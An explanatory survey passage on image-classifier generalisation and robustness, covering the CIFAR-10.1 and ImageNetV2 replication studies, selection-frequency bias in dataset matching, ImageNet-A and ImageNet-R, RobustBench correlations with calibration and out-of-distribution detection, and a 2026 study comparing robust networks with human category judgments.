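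### New test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

For more than a decade, researchers have chosen between models using the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. If this has produced models that suit those particular images, accuracy should fall on new images of the same kind. *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) collected about 2,000 new images and found that the accuracy of well-known networks fell from 93% to about 85%. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues then extended the experiment to ImageNet in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*

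Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, repeating the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10.1, they drew 2,000 images from the same larger collection as the original set, matched its mix of search keywords and labelled the images themselves. For ImageNetV2, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in about the same period as the original images. At least ten paid workers saw each photograph in a grid and selected the pictures that showed a given class. The share of workers who select an image is its *selection frequency*. Recht and colleagues chose ten images per class, 10,000 in all, so that their selection frequencies matched those of the original validation images.

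Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. With sampling margins of about one point, chance can't explain this. Yet the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line predicts the new accuracy well from the old one:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.69\,a_{\text{old}} - 72.7\% \qquad \text{ImageNet: } a_{\text{new}} = 1.11\,a_{\text{old}} - 20.2\%$$

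If years of reuse had caused the fall, later models should have lost the most, because researchers had more chances to adapt them to the old images. Each point gained on the old images would then have come with a gain of less than a point on the new ones, but both slopes are above 1, so it came with more than a point. Recht and colleagues conclude that the new images are slightly harder and that adaptation to the old test sets is an unlikely cause of the fall. They can't rule out that reuse lowered every model's result by the same amount.

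They also take the slopes to mean that more accurate models are more robust to the change, but the slopes are weaker evidence for that. In a simple model from their own paper, every image has a difficulty, drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and every classifier has a skill $s$. Its accuracy is then

$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right),$$

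where $\Phi$ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the new images are harder but equally varied, $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ falls by the same amount for every classifier. The CIFAR-10 results fit this closely:

| Model | Old images | New images | Fall in accuracy | Fall in $\Phi^{-1}(a)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 points | 0.45 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 points | 0.47 |
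| ResNet-110 | 93.5% | 85.2% | 8.3 points | 0.47 |
| Random features (no deep network) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 points | 0.45 |

The best model lost as much as the worst on this scale. It lost fewer percentage points because the same change on this scale is a smaller change in accuracy when accuracy is near 100%.

Small changes in how images were selected had a large effect on accuracy. When Recht and colleagues used only images that at least 70% of the workers had selected, accuracy was on average 3.2 percentage points lower than on the original test set, instead of 11.8. When they used the ten most frequently selected images of each class, it was 2.1 points higher. All these images had correct labels and came from the same pool.

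*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the fall in ImageNet accuracy to how the new images were matched to the originals. With only ten workers per image, measured selection frequencies are noisy. An image that 60% of all people would select still gets at least eight votes out of ten about 17% of the time. The Flickr pool contained many such doubtful images, whereas most had already been filtered out of the original dataset. A new image with eight votes was therefore more likely than an original image with eight votes to have received more votes than its true selection frequency warranted.

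When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones, although the two sets were supposed to match. Correcting for this mismatch reduced the average fall in accuracy from 11.7 points to an estimated 3.6 ± 1.5 points. The remaining fall includes any effect of adaptation to the old images as well as all other differences between the two sets, so reusing ImageNet has done little to distort standard accuracy.

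These studies mostly tested ordinary models, and few researchers have repeated them with adversarial attacks. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on CIFAR-10.1 and other variants of CIFAR-10, and found that networks with higher robust accuracy on the original images also had higher accuracy under attack on the variants. Models therefore seem to keep their ranking for l-infinity robustness too.

### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

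The older test sets leave little room for improvement on unaltered images. A simple classifier trained on features from the 7-billion-parameter model in *DINOv3* (2025) correctly labels 99.6% of CIFAR-10 and 96.0% of CIFAR-100. Such models can still differ in accuracy on harder collections of natural images.

*Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) introduced ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The researchers downloaded many pictures and kept only those that a ResNet-50 network misclassified and for which it gave the correct class a probability of at most 15%. The "A" stands for adversarial, which here refers only to this selection. ResNet-50 therefore scores close to zero, and a low score for another model partly shows that it makes the same mistakes as ResNet-50.

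ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), contains 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 classes, such as a cartoon of a lighthouse. Workers on the original ImageNet had instructions to leave out drawings and paintings, so a model trained only on ImageNet gets few such examples. Neither dataset has a perturbation budget, and a score on either doesn't measure how well a model withstands an attack.

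### What robust accuracy predicts

Croce and colleagues used the networks in RobustBench's collection to study which other properties correlate with robust accuracy. Networks with higher robust accuracy also tended to have higher standard accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, whose images come partly from another source. But more robust networks often have higher standard accuracy on the original images too, and that alone could produce the correlation. Recht and colleagues had tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on their new images, and it fell almost exactly on the same line as the ordinary networks, so its robustness brought no extra benefit there.

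Networks that are robust against l-infinity attacks tend to be worse calibrated than ordinary ones, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy less well. Most are underconfident, and in the worst case confidence and accuracy differed by 70 points on average. A simple fix for part of this is to divide all the class scores by a constant, the temperature, before turning them into probabilities. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73%. A temperature of 0.5 raises this to 88% without changing the predicted class. Croce and colleagues found that the best temperature was below 1 for most l-infinity networks. Adjusting it removed much of the calibration gap between these networks and ordinary ones, but not all of it. Networks trained against l2 attacks could be better calibrated than ordinary ones even without the adjustment.

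Detection of unfamiliar images shows a similar split. None of the CIFAR-10 classes fits a photograph of a house number, so a network trained on CIFAR-10 should ideally be unsure how to classify one. Croce and colleagues measured how well networks' confidence separated CIFAR-10 images from those in three other datasets. Networks trained against l-infinity attacks did worse than ordinary ones, and extra training data did not help them as it did ordinary networks. Networks trained against l2 attacks did about as well as ordinary ones, and one whose training explicitly covered unfamiliar images did better.

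Croce and colleagues found no strong relation between robust accuracy and privacy, which they tested by trying to tell from a network's confidence whether an image had been in its training set. Their success depended mainly on how much more accurate the network was on training images than on test images. More robust networks did have smaller relative differences in robust accuracy between classes. All these results date from 2021 and describe CIFAR-10 networks, so newer networks trained on millions of synthetic images may behave differently.

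### Robust networks and human categories

In a November 2026 study, Reznik and colleagues found that robust ImageNet networks agree with people less often than people agree with one another. They were testing whether robustness makes a network see more as people do, an idea encouraged by evidence that adversarially trained networks share some sensitivities with human vision.

They chose two convolutional networks, ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L, and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L. For each pair of networks, they searched for pictures on which one network confidently saw class $A$ and the other class $B$. If $f(A \mid x)$ and $g(B \mid x)$ are the probabilities that the two networks give to these classes for picture $x$, the search minimised

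$$-\log f(A \mid x) - \log g(B \mid x).$$

The search adjusted the 130 numbers that controlled an image generator instead of changing pixels directly, so the pictures contained recognisable shapes rather than noise. Reznik and colleagues used eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. They made three pictures for each combination of six pairs of networks and 56 ordered pairs of classes, which gave 1,008 pictures. Ten people judged every picture by choosing one of the two classes and stating how certain they were.

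| Network | Standard accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Agreement with people on pictures aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |

People usually agreed with one another about the pictures. The majority choice of nine participants matched the tenth's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten agreed, the networks matched them only 45.3% to 54.5% of the time.

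The design forces the four agreement figures to average 50%, but one network could still have scored far above that if the others had scored lower. In simulations where people shared one network's category preferences, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The real experiment therefore shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but it can't show how far all four are from people in general.

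Pictures made to fool other networks suit that question better. On these, the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time. Another 17 robust networks from RobustBench ranged from 60.7% to 73.2%, all below the average agreement between two people. ResNet-101, the least robust of the four, agreed with people more often than Swin-L, the most robust. Among the 17, network size, standard accuracy and accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack did not correlate significantly with human agreement. With only 17 networks, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach significance, so the analysis could have missed a moderate one.

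These results are consistent with the networks' robust accuracy, because adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within a small distance of natural images, and the generated pictures lie outside that range. The study included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show whether adversarial training brings a network closer to human categories or further from them. In earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to agree with the robust network when it and an ordinary one gave different answers.
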